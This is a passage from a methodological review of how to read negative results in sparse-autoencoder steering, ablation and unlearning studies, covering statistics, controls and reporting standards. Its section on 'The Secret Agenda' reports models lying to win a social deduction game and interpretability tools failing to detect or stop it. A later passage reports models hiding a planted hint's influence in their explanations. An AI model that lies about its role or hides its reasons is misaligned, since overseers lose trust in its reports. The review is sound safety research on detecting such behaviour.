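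Variation within a single latent matters even more for a test of control. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, where each SAE used its own tokens, 67% of the variance was between positions for the same latent in the same dictionary. Noël could not explain this variance by the position in the text or the latent's strength. If a study measures only one token per latent, that token may be one where the latent has little effect. It is safer to measure several tokens, chosen by a rule fixed in advance and shared by all the dictionaries in the comparison.

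The way a study reports effects can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a dictionary's latents with similarly rare latents from a random dictionary. By raw KL divergence, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When Noël divided each effect by the length of the change to the activation, the ratio was 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant.

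Raw divergence measures how much the model's output changes when the latent is removed, while the adjusted figure measures how sensitive the model is to changes along the latent's direction. The adjustment doesn't fully correct for the length of the change, because divergence grows roughly with the square of that length when changes are small. Doubling the latent's value would then roughly quadruple the raw divergence from ablating it and still double the adjusted figure.

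An evaluation should also state how it handles special tokens, because including the first token of each text lowered the explained variance of one Gemma Scope dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5.

### Setting the strength

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations. At the layers they steered, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, using the instruction-tuned version of each model. Adding 10 units along a direction therefore amounts to 29% of the average activation length in Llama but only 0.6% in Qwen. A researcher who reused a coefficient from Llama in Qwen would probably find no effect.

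The same study steered a Qwen latent that fires on philosophy of mind while the model answered three everyday requests, such as how to make tomato soup or change a flat tyre. None of 45 answers contained the philosophical vocabulary at a strength of 500, but 25 of 45 did at 1,000. The stronger steering also damaged the text, cutting the variety of words to 39% of normal, so the result shows an effect on vocabulary but not coherent control. By contrast, steering a Llama latent at a strength of 10 brought its vocabulary into 50% to 80% of everyday answers, and the text stayed as varied as usual.

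Researchers can also vary a latent's strength to test whether its label describes its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one Qwen latent "AI self-disclaimer", because it fires on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the answers with a disclaimer.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
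|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the latent removed the disclaimers, which suggests that it does not simply cause them. At +500, the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Suppressing a similar latent in Gemma reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, and the model spoke as "we" in all of them, up from 6%. These answers were less damaged, with 89% passing the same test of repetition and word variety.

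Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label taken from activating text describes when the latent fires but may not describe what its direction causes. A study that only strengthened the Qwen latent would have found no increase in disclaimers and might have reported that the latent doesn't control them. How often a label fails to match the direction's effect is unknown. The evidence consists of two latents, one of which produced mostly damaged text. A screen of 50 Qwen latents found no other case with coherent text, but it had little chance of finding one, because Qwen's text usually became incoherent at the strengths that changed its style.

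### Comparing methods at an equal shift in output

Strength is also a problem when a study compares latents with another method, such as a supervised direction. The same α can change the output a lot with one method and hardly at all with the other. Kaneko and colleagues therefore compare interventions at an equal shift in the output distribution. For each method, the researcher adjusts α until the average divergence from the original model reaches a chosen budget *B*:

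$$\text{average of } D_{KL}\big(p_{original}\,\|\,p_{steered}(\alpha)\big) = B$$

The researcher compares the effects on the target behaviour only after this step. Kaneko and colleagues choose the budgets and strengths on one set of examples and run the final test on another. Of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they use 491 to find the latents, 163 to set the strength and 163 for the final test.

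Suppose that at α = 8, a latent raises the refusal rate by 10 points with a divergence of 0.05, while a supervised direction raises it by 40 points with a divergence of 0.8. The supervised direction has four times the effect at this α, but also sixteen times the divergence. If divergence grows roughly with the square of α, reducing the supervised direction's α to about 2 would lower its divergence to 0.05. If the effect on refusals is roughly proportional to α, it would then also be about 10 points, and the two methods would be equally efficient.

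An equal shift in the output doesn't guarantee equal damage, because changing from answering to refusing is itself a large shift. Using several budgets also helps, since some latents may have no visible effect until the push is fairly strong.

### Measuring damage and side effects

A behaviour may disappear under steering only because the text has broken down. One Qwen latent seemed to suppress philosophical vocabulary at high strength, but 89% of the outputs were word loops or nonsense. Automatic checks can miss this kind of damage. In the disclaimer experiment, detectors for very short answers and repeated words flagged none of the outputs at +500, although the variety of words had fallen to 46% of normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also warn against judging fluency by the probability the unsteered model assigns to the text, because repetitive text is predictable and can score better than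 a real change of style. They recommend measuring the variety of words at every strength.

Side effects can also occur in text that reads well. Duan measured two kinds for 300 latents in each of four models, with α = 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. The first is instability, meaning that the same push changes the output differently in different contexts. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the scores for all possible next tokens in context *i*, and Δ̄ is the average change over *n* contexts, then

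$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)\right|$$

Collateral change is the number of latents at a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

Average stability was about 0.80 to 0.88 in the groups tested on Pythia-70M but only 0.21 to 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the individual changes are all about the same size, a stability of 0.22 means that the average change is at most 22% as large as a typical one. A study that reports only an average over prompts could therefore find almost no effect, even though the latent affects the output on every prompt.

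Duan also tried to predict side effects without steering, from properties such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours. Duan then tested the predictions on new text by steering latents rated clean or messy, and repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large to see whether width mattered.

| | 32K latents | 128K latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over predicting from firing frequency | 0.451 | 0.420 |
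| Gain over predicting from activation strength | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Collateral change, clean and messy latents | 0.209 and 0.281 (p = 0.0001) | 0.248 and 0.293 (p = 0.09) |
| Stability, clean and messy latents | 0.220 and 0.212 (p = 0.28) | 0.260 and 0.222 (p = 0.08) |

Side effects were predictable at both widths, but choosing latents by these predictions significantly reduced collateral change only at 32K. This is weak evidence that width matters, because the latents rated clean had less collateral change at both widths. Each group in the 32K test also had only 25 latents, so the non-significant result at the other width could be due to chance.

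The ranking also depended on strength. In GPT-2 small, latents rated clean caused less collateral change at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but not clearly at 2, so a latent that seems precise at one strength may not be at another.

### When several latents do the same job

Ablating one latent may change little because other latents compensate for its loss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

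Three changes at once also add up to a larger push. If *k* directions are perpendicular and each has length one, their sum has length √*k*, or about 1.7 for three. These three overlapped slightly, so the combined push was 1.9 times as long as a single one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore ran comparisons of about the same total size:

| Suppressed | Answers with codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
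| The philosophy latent alone, twice as strongly | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

The particular combination clearly mattered compared with random directions and other sets. The evidence that suppressing three latents does more damage than suppressing one is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the first two rows just overlap. In Llama, suppressing one latent with the same total push did a similar amount of damage (12.5% of answers, compared with 20.8% for three). A group test therefore needs a single-latent comparison with the same total push. The experiment measured damage to unrelated tasks, but the same reasoning applies to a target behaviour. If any one of several latents is enough to sustain the behaviour, ablating them one at a time will show no effect.

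### An audit of latents that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions also cause those mistakes. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and 4B models, with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16K and 65K latents at two layers of each model. The questions came from eight datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. Each question appeared in three prompt formats and four answer orders.

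Multiple-choice questions give a precise outcome, the margin between the scores for the correct letter and the strongest wrong one:

$$m = z_{correct} - z_{wrong}$$

A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer.

The latents did contain information about mistakes. Classifiers using up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. To choose latents for intervention, the team proceeded in four steps:

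1. Rank latents by how much they contributed to predictions of errors, confidence and uncertainty. Those found without using the text of the correct or strongest wrong answer numbered 81,304, counted separately for each model, layer and width.
2. Remove latents that depended strongly on the prompt format, the answer letter, the answer order or the topic, along with those that fired too often or too rarely or gave inconsistent predictions. This left 2,205.
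3. Keep the 300 with the best remaining scores.
4. Estimate each latent's direct effect on the margin, and keep those with a consistent or large effect. This left 55.

The estimate in the last step is called direct logit attribution:

$$C = A\; d\cdot(u_{correct}-u_{wrong})$$

*A* is the latent's highest value in the relevant part of the prompt, *d* is its decoder direction, and *u* is the direction that raises the score of an answer letter at the end of the network. For example, if *A* is 5 and the inner product of *d* and *u* is 0.1, the latent directly raises the margin by 0.5.

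This selection is stricter than choosing latents by their labels, but it could also remove latents that control the answer. Direct logit attribution does not measure effects that pass through later layers. A latent that makes the model choose "A" regardless of the question would control many answers, but the second step is designed to remove it.

The team then changed one latent at a time on test questions, using up to ten prompts where that latent fired most strongly. They used zero ablation, mean ablation, and steering by one, two and four standard deviations of the latent's value. They applied each change to every token of the question, every token of the answer options, or only the last token. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen active latents. A third set of latents came from their adaptation of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers.

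| Latents and tokens changed | Tests | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
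| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

On questions and options together, the selected latents changed the margin more than random ones (0.187 compared with 0.146) and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.189% compared with 0.058%). Both differences were statistically significant. But the selected latents turned 36 right answers into wrong ones while correcting 35, so they did not improve the model's accuracy. The direction of their effect was no more consistent across prompt formats and answer orders than that of random latents. Random latents had the larger effect at the last token.

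The small number of corrected answers is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. Changing the margin by 0.187 moves a tie between two answers only to about 55:45. In more than 90% of both models' mistakes, the strongest wrong answer had a probability of at least 70%, meaning a margin of −0.85 or lower. A change of 0.187 could rarely correct such a mistake, even if it always went in the right direction. The margin is a more sensitive measure, and it did show an effect.

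Some interventions were probably also very weak. At the last token, the typical selected latent fired on about 0.13% of prompts. If its value is similar each time it fires, its standard deviation over all prompts is about 3.6% of that value (√0.0013), so steering by four standard deviations would raise an active latent by only 14%. This applies mainly to the last token, because latents may fire on more prompts when activity anywhere in the question or options is counted. On questions and options, the average change in the margin grew from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, far less than the fourfold increase a proportional response would give. Only about half of the latent–prompt pairs showed a steady increase.

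There are also far fewer independent tests than the table suggests. Each pair of latent and prompt counts five times, once per intervention, so the 35 corrections could come from as few as seven pairs. The ten prompts for a latent may be versions of the same question, since each question had twelve versions.

Changing a single HalluSAE latent can move the margin a long way. The average effect was more than ten times that of the selected latents, but changing HalluSAE latents did not correct significantly more answers. About 95% of the latents HalluSAE relied on failed the audit's check for dependence on format, letters, order or topic. The HalluSAE latents also fired far more often than the selected ones, on a median of 58% of prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the selection method from the effect of how often the latents fire.

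The audit supports the narrow conclusion that these latents influence the model's preference between answers without reliably correcting its mistakes. It doesn't test whether several latents together would do better, and its main results combine both dictionary widths, so they don't show whether this conclusion depends on width.

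## Stating how far a negative result reaches

Many negative results about SAEs have the form "we changed these latents and the behaviour stayed the same". Such a result doesn't by itself show that the model has no feature for the behaviour, or that SAEs can't control it. Several other explanations are possible, and a researcher can check most of them.

### Possible causes and how to check them

| Possible cause | Check |
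|---|---|
| The model has no such feature | Look for a supervised direction that controls the behaviour. Finding one makes this explanation unlikely. |
| The model spreads the feature over many directions | Change the relevant latents as a group, and compare this with single-latent changes of the same total size. |
| The dictionary missed the feature | Repeat the search with other widths, L0 values, training texts and random starts. |
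| The researcher picked the wrong latents | Choose latents by their effect on the output, and test a random sample as well. |
| The intervention was too weak or in the wrong place | Try several strengths, layers and sets of tokens, and give each strength relative to the length of the activations. |
| Later parts of the model compensated for the change | Measure the effect on activations just after the intervention and again at the last layer. |
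| The outcome measure was too coarse | Measure the probability of the behaviour as well as the text. |
| The prompts were unrepresentative | Use several kinds of prompt, including some on which the latents fire, and report each kind separately. |

A component can matter in normal operation even if removing it barely changes the output, because later components can compensate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites experiments in which researchers ablated attention heads and later components partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied from one input to another.

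The supervised direction, the positive control described earlier, is usually the best check to start with, because if it works, it rules out problems with the layer, the prompts and the outcome measure at once. But no check can confirm that the model lacks the feature. Checks can only make other explanations less likely, and the feature could still be at an untested layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

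### The Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether language models lie when lying helps them win a game, and whether SAE latents can detect or prevent the lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented transcript of the earlier rounds, in which it is secretly the leader of the Fascist side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a model that tells the truth will probably lose.

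All 38 models in the main test lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and gave no error bars because there were too few trials. Even a model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, and one lie in two trials is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 99%. The test shows that all these models can lie in this setting, but not how often they do.

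The SAE experiments covered only a few of the models. For Gemma, the team checked Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most stayed inactive while the model lied, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

For steering, they used a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire to adjust latents in Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with teams of Snails and Slugs, the model led the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail. Setting deception-related latents to −1, the lowest value, or to +1 didn't stop this. In total, they steered more than 100 latents with deception-related labels without preventing the lies.

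Turning down a latent for bananas did, however, stop the model from mentioning bananas. This informal positive control shows that the dashboard was working, but making a model avoid a topic may be much easier than changing its decision. A better control would be another decision that some latent is known to change.

The table applies the list of causes to the steering result, based on the main text of the paper.

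| Possible cause | Status |
|---|---|
| No such feature in the model | Open, because there was no supervised direction for comparison |
| Feature spread over many directions | Open, because the team appears to have adjusted latents one at a time |
| Feature missing from the dictionary | Open, because the steering used one dictionary |
| Wrong latents | Likely, because the team chose latents by their labels |
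| Intervention too weak or misplaced | Partly addressed by the banana latent, but the size of the change relative to the activations is unknown |
| Compensation by later parts | Open |
| Outcome too coarse | Open, because the outcome was whether the model lied, not how likely it was to lie |
| Unrepresentative prompts | Open, because the behavioural test used several versions of the game but the steering account describes only one |

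Poor selection of latents is a strong candidate explanation because latents with similar labels were mostly inactive during the lies in Gemma. Suppressing an inactive latent removes nothing, although a setting of −1 may push the activation below zero. The model may also represent its answer as a move in a game instead of as deception, so latents that fire on text about betrayal would then be the wrong ones to change. DeLeeuw and colleagues mention inaccurate labels and distributed computation as possible explanations. They call their findings preliminary, but their subtitle, "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", is a much stronger claim.

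They got a more positive result when they didn't rely on the latents' labels. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the latents on prompts where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups separated clearly in plots of the latents' values. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", which describe topics and formats. Since the prompts combined phrases from a fixed library, these latents may have reflected the prompts' wording rather than the model's decision. The team also used the same 149 prompts to pick these latents from about 65,000 and to plot them, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

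The behavioural result for 38 models doesn't extend the steering result beyond Llama 3.3 70B. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers need to say which properties of a mechanism, such as its function or position, they expect to be the same in another model. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random starts for each size. The heads appeared at a similar point in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. If even such a simple mechanism can be in different places in closely related models, a failure to steer one model at one layer is weak evidence about the other 37.

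### An unlearning result that later work revised

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model by changing its latents. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

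They first tried a single latent in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B model, which fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. Their example question concerned antibiotic resistance in bats. Whenever the latent fired, they set it to a fixed value:

| Value of the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | The correct answer keeps a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
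| −10 to −15 | The correct answer starts to lose probability |
| −18 to −20 | A wrong answer has a probability above 99% |

A study that tried only zero ablation would have reported that this latent doesn't control the answer. When set to −20, the latent did control it, with little damage to predictions on ordinary text. But a latent is never negative in normal operation, and the highest value the researchers saw was 10.88, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on this latent.

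For the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 59. They discarded latents that fired often on Wikipedia text, kept those that fired most often on text related to biological weapons, and set 10, 20 or 50 of them to a negative value whenever they fired. This suppressed as much knowledge as RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model's weights. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but appeared to damage predictions on ordinary web text less. They concluded that either SAE training or the intervention would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed.

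About six months later, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, returned to the problem with the same model, layer and dictionary width. Their method differs from Farrell's in several ways:

1. It selects latents by their average squared value on the hazardous text relative to ordinary text, instead of by how often they fire.
2. For each prompt, it calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent fires. It intervenes only if that share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts.
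3. When it intervenes, it sets the selected latents to a negative value at every token, including those where they were inactive.

The dictionary also had a higher L0, 142 instead of about 59. The table gives the percentage of questions each version of the model answered correctly and its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
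| Original model | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.22 | 99.03 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 | 7.21 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 29.64 | 99.34 | 7.78 |

The original model scores 100% because the researchers kept only questions it always answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the new method removed almost all of the model's advantage on the hazardous questions. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from many settings tried on the same test questions. According to its title, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports another success with a conditional intervention.

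The original failure therefore wasn't due to the model, the layer or the number of latents. Muhamed and colleagues prove that checking the whole prompt first reduces damage without weakening the effect, as long as the check never excludes a hazardous prompt. But they also changed the selection of latents, the tokens and the L0, so the comparison doesn't show which change fixed the failure.

Even where they succeed, both methods leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. The latents may mainly detect biology questions, after which any large push might disrupt the answer. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the rule for when to intervene but pushing along the directions of random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions suppressed much less knowledge than the chosen ones, but in the older Gemma 2B they worked just as well. A team claiming that particular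 latents carry the knowledge needs to run this control on its own model and dictionary.

### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the main negative results concern only detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept in advance and the SAE has to find or change it. They think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks or what a model represents while adding two numbers. An "unknown" concept can be an ordinary one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

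Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the difference. A linear probe starts with more information than a detector built on SAE latents, because the SAE loses part of the activation. In steering, SAEs compete with prompting, and developers have trained language models to follow instructions. Neither a probe nor a prompt can produce a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for. The researchers don't rule out that SAEs can succeed with known concepts, and they cite more recent work in which SAEs came closer to other methods or beat them.

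The opposing view is that repeated failures on different tasks are evidence against the method itself. If latents matched the model's features, they should be useful for detecting and changing those features. SAE detectors failed to beat simple baselines in 113 classification tasks, and AxBench found similar problems with 500 concepts. The first attempt at unlearning with SAEs damaged unrelated knowledge more than fine-tuning did. Google DeepMind's team deprioritised SAE research after its own experiments on harmful intent.

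How much evidence these failures provide together depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a sound method would fail a typical test 50% of the time because of poor choices in the study, and an unsound one would fail 90% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the method is unsound by 1.8, and four independent failures multiply them by 1.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 10. If all four tests failed because they used the same unsuitable dictionaries, they provide little more evidence than one failure. These probabilities are invented, but many of the real studies did use the same Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope dictionaries.

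The studies also differ in what they measure. Most compare SAEs with another method, and a latent can control a behaviour even if prompting controls it better. Negative results from these comparisons are good evidence that SAEs weren't the best available tool for the tasks, but much weaker evidence that the dictionaries lack the relevant features.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't change how to interpret *The Secret Agenda*, because deception was a known concept there. Claims about previously unknown concepts still need testing. Once an SAE has suggested that surprise predicts clicks, surprise is a known concept, and a researcher can test the claim on new headlines without the SAE. Someone who defends SAEs by pointing to possible flaws in every negative study has to say what result would count against SAEs. A failure in a study that had already checked the causes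 listed above would be a reasonable choice.

### Intervals and equivalence tests

A statistically non-significant effect isn't necessarily small. Suppose a model lies in 90 of 100 games normally and in 88 of 100 when a researcher suppresses a latent. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 7. The result is therefore compatible both with the latent having no effect on lying and with its suppression preventing one lie in ten.

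An equivalence test asks whether the effect is smaller than a margin that the researcher chose before the experiment. With a margin of 5 points, the usual version tests two claims: that the latent doesn't lower the rate of lying by 5 points or more, and that it doesn't raise it by 5 points or more. Both pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points. For rates *p*₀ and *p*₁ in two separate sets of *n* games, the interval is approximately

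$$(p_1-p_0)\;\pm\;1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

In the example, the interval runs from −9.3 to +5.3 points, so the researcher can't claim equivalence. If the latent had no effect and the model lied 90% of the time, the researcher would need about 620 games per condition for an 80% chance of passing the test. Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce this number, but the analysis then has to pair the games that share a prompt.

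The margin should reflect the purpose of the study. A 5-point fall in lying is useless to someone who wants a reliable safeguard, but it may be important to someone testing whether the model uses the latent at all.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a general method for reporting such experiments. The researcher has to state three things: the population of prompts, the population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The result is then an estimate of the average score over both populations, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for it without further assumptions about how the scores vary:

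$$\hat\theta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent runs and *δ* is the permitted chance of error. The interval must be wider if the researcher checks results during the experiment and stops when they look convincing, or if the study tests many latents. The table gives the margin of error after 100 runs per latent, using Asiaee's formulas with *δ* = 0.05.

| Procedure | Margin of error |
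|---|---|
| One latent, number of runs fixed in advance | ±0.14 |
| 100 latents, number of runs fixed in advance | ±0.20 |
| One latent, researcher may stop at any time | ±0.26 |

These intervals are wide because they allow for the worst case. For yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed number of runs, exact binomial intervals are narrower. Asiaee also describes intervals that adapt to the observed variation and remain valid if the researcher stops early. In a test on GPT-2 small, showing that a group of 13 attention heads restored at least 90% of the original behaviour took 102 runs with this method and 1,875 with the simpler method for early stopping.

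The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value from another image. When that chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Each figure holds only for the kind of intervention used to measure it. Likewise, a null result at one steering strength doesn't rule out an effect at another.

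A result can also depend on which prompts were used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that an individual connection's effect on the output of GPT-2 small varied greatly between prompts of the same kind. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeating the whole analysis on each. In an SAE study, the repeated analysis should include selecting the latents, and the resampling should keep all versions of the same request together. If different datasets lead to different latents, a null result for one selection may not hold for another.

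### Why an exact zero isn't proof of no effect

Many studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Suppose a model in the Snails and Slugs game gives "Snail", the lie, a probability of 95% and "Slug", the truth, a probability of 5%. If steering changes these to 55% and 45%, the model still writes "Snail". If this happened in all 100 games, the measured effect would be exactly zero every time, and an ordinary confidence interval based on the variation between games would have zero width. Yet the truth has become nine times as likely, which would be obvious if the researcher sampled answers according to their probabilities.

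Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tests equivalence only on a continuous measure, such as the change in the probabilities of two possible next tokens, and does not accept an exact zero under greedy decoding as evidence of equivalence. A change in those probabilities doesn't show that the written answer would differ, so he reports the written answer as a separate outcome and doesn't use either result to make up for a failed result on the other.

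He also warns against raising the strength until the text changes, because this amounts to searching for a positive result. A researcher can still test several strengths by choosing them in advance on separate prompts and reporting every result.

### How many latents a null result covers

Suppose a researcher draws 100 latents at random from a dictionary of 16,384 and finds that none affects the behaviour. If a fraction *q* of all latents had an effect, the chance of missing every one of them would be about (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest fraction compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

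$$q = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.0295$$

About 3% of the dictionary, or some 480 latents, could still control the behaviour. Ruling out a smaller number takes a much larger sample:

| Number of effective latents to rule out | Random latents to test without finding any |
|---|---|
| 480 | 100 |
| 100 | about 480 |
| 10 | about 4,200 |
| 1 | about 15,600 |

A random sample can show that effective latents are uncommon, but showing that there are none requires testing nearly the whole dictionary. The calculation also assumes that the test never misses an effective latent. If it detects only half of them, because the intervention is weak or there are few prompts, there could still be about 970 effective latents after 100 null results.

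The failure of latents that a researcher picked by hand doesn't limit how many other latents might work. The latents in *The Secret Agenda* came from a search for labels related to deception, so they aren't a random sample of the dictionary. If such labels reliably identified the latents that control deception, failures among these latents would be more informative than failures among random ones, but the experiment leaves open whether they do. The result therefore applies only to the latents that such a search returns.

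Testing a random sample of latents as well as the selected ones shows whether the selection method finds effective latents and roughly how common effective latents are in the dictionary.

### Proposed standards for causal claims

Saying that a latent controls a behaviour is a causal claim, and several proposals from 2026 set out what such a claim should include. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow from economics, where researchers usually state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. They ask authors to do five things:

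1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the method that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, report a test, show how the result changes if the assumption is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

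Work on SAEs commonly assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative, that its latents can't be broken down further, that each latent represents one concept, and that the dictionary includes every feature that matters for the behaviour. A claim that no latent controls a behaviour depends most on the last assumption, which is rarely plausible for a single dictionary.

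An audit of ten papers found that none had a section listing such assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, found the same, but it adds little support because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they were unlikely to find a section in the main text. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers fail to do so.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, using refusal as an example. A probe that predicts refusals shows an association. Changing the activations and seeing more refusals shows the effect of an intervention under the tested conditions. The claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is counterfactual and needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

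They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they consider, and which alternative explanations their evidence can't tell apart. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They regard the failure of SAE detectors on shifted data as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better rather than abandon them.

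Eftekharizadeh mainly proposes controls for positive results. In his experiments, he added a sentence before a multiple-choice question stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, but their explanations attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. He wanted to know whether the models still used the hint internally when explaining their answers.

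In one model, he found a direction that predicted the hinted answer well and had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. He then fitted another direction the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it contained no information about the hint, and it still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Comparing only with random directions would have made the result look much more specific than it was. An SAE study can use the same control by shuffling the labels of the two prompt groups and repeating its whole selection of latents.

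Eftekharizadeh requires a positive result to beat a control that changes the activations by a similar amount. When a test fails, he concludes only that the effect is "not established" for the intervention, place, strength and outcome tested. One model passed, but only on a single outcome, and the intervention and control changed the activations by different amounts, so he reports both the pass and these reasons to doubt it.

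Good statistics can't replace these assumptions. Asiaee states that his intervals measure uncertainty about a chosen score and don't show that the score captures the right mechanism. If an experiment tests the wrong latents, even a very narrow interval around zero applies only to those latents.

Someone who only wants a filter that works can test it on realistic prompts without proving that its latents are the model's true features. A researcher needs the assumptions to go from "this intervention did not work" to "the model has no feature for this" or "no SAE could do this".

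### Rewriting an overbroad claim

A reader of *The Secret Agenda* might summarise it like this:

> Sparse autoencoder features cannot control deception in language models.

The evidence supports a narrower statement:

> In Llama 3.3 70B, we searched one dictionary for latents with automatic labels related to deception and set them to the lowest and highest values in the steering dashboard. None of these changes stopped the model from lying about its role in a social deduction game. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. We did not test a supervised direction or measure changes in the probability of lying, so we cannot say whether the model has a feature that controls this behaviour or whether other latents would have worked.

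The second version specifies the model, how the team chose latents, the intervention and the outcome. It also includes the positive control and lists the explanations that remain open. It would be stronger with the number of games per latent and a confidence interval for the change in the lying rate. Ma and colleagues limited their conclusion about reasoning features in a similar way.

### Reporting checklist

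A report that features did not control a behaviour should include:

1. **Claim.** Say whether the result concerns certain latents, a way of choosing latents, a whole dictionary or the model itself.
2. **Model and layer.** Give the exact model version and every layer tested. Don't extend the result to other models without evidence from them.
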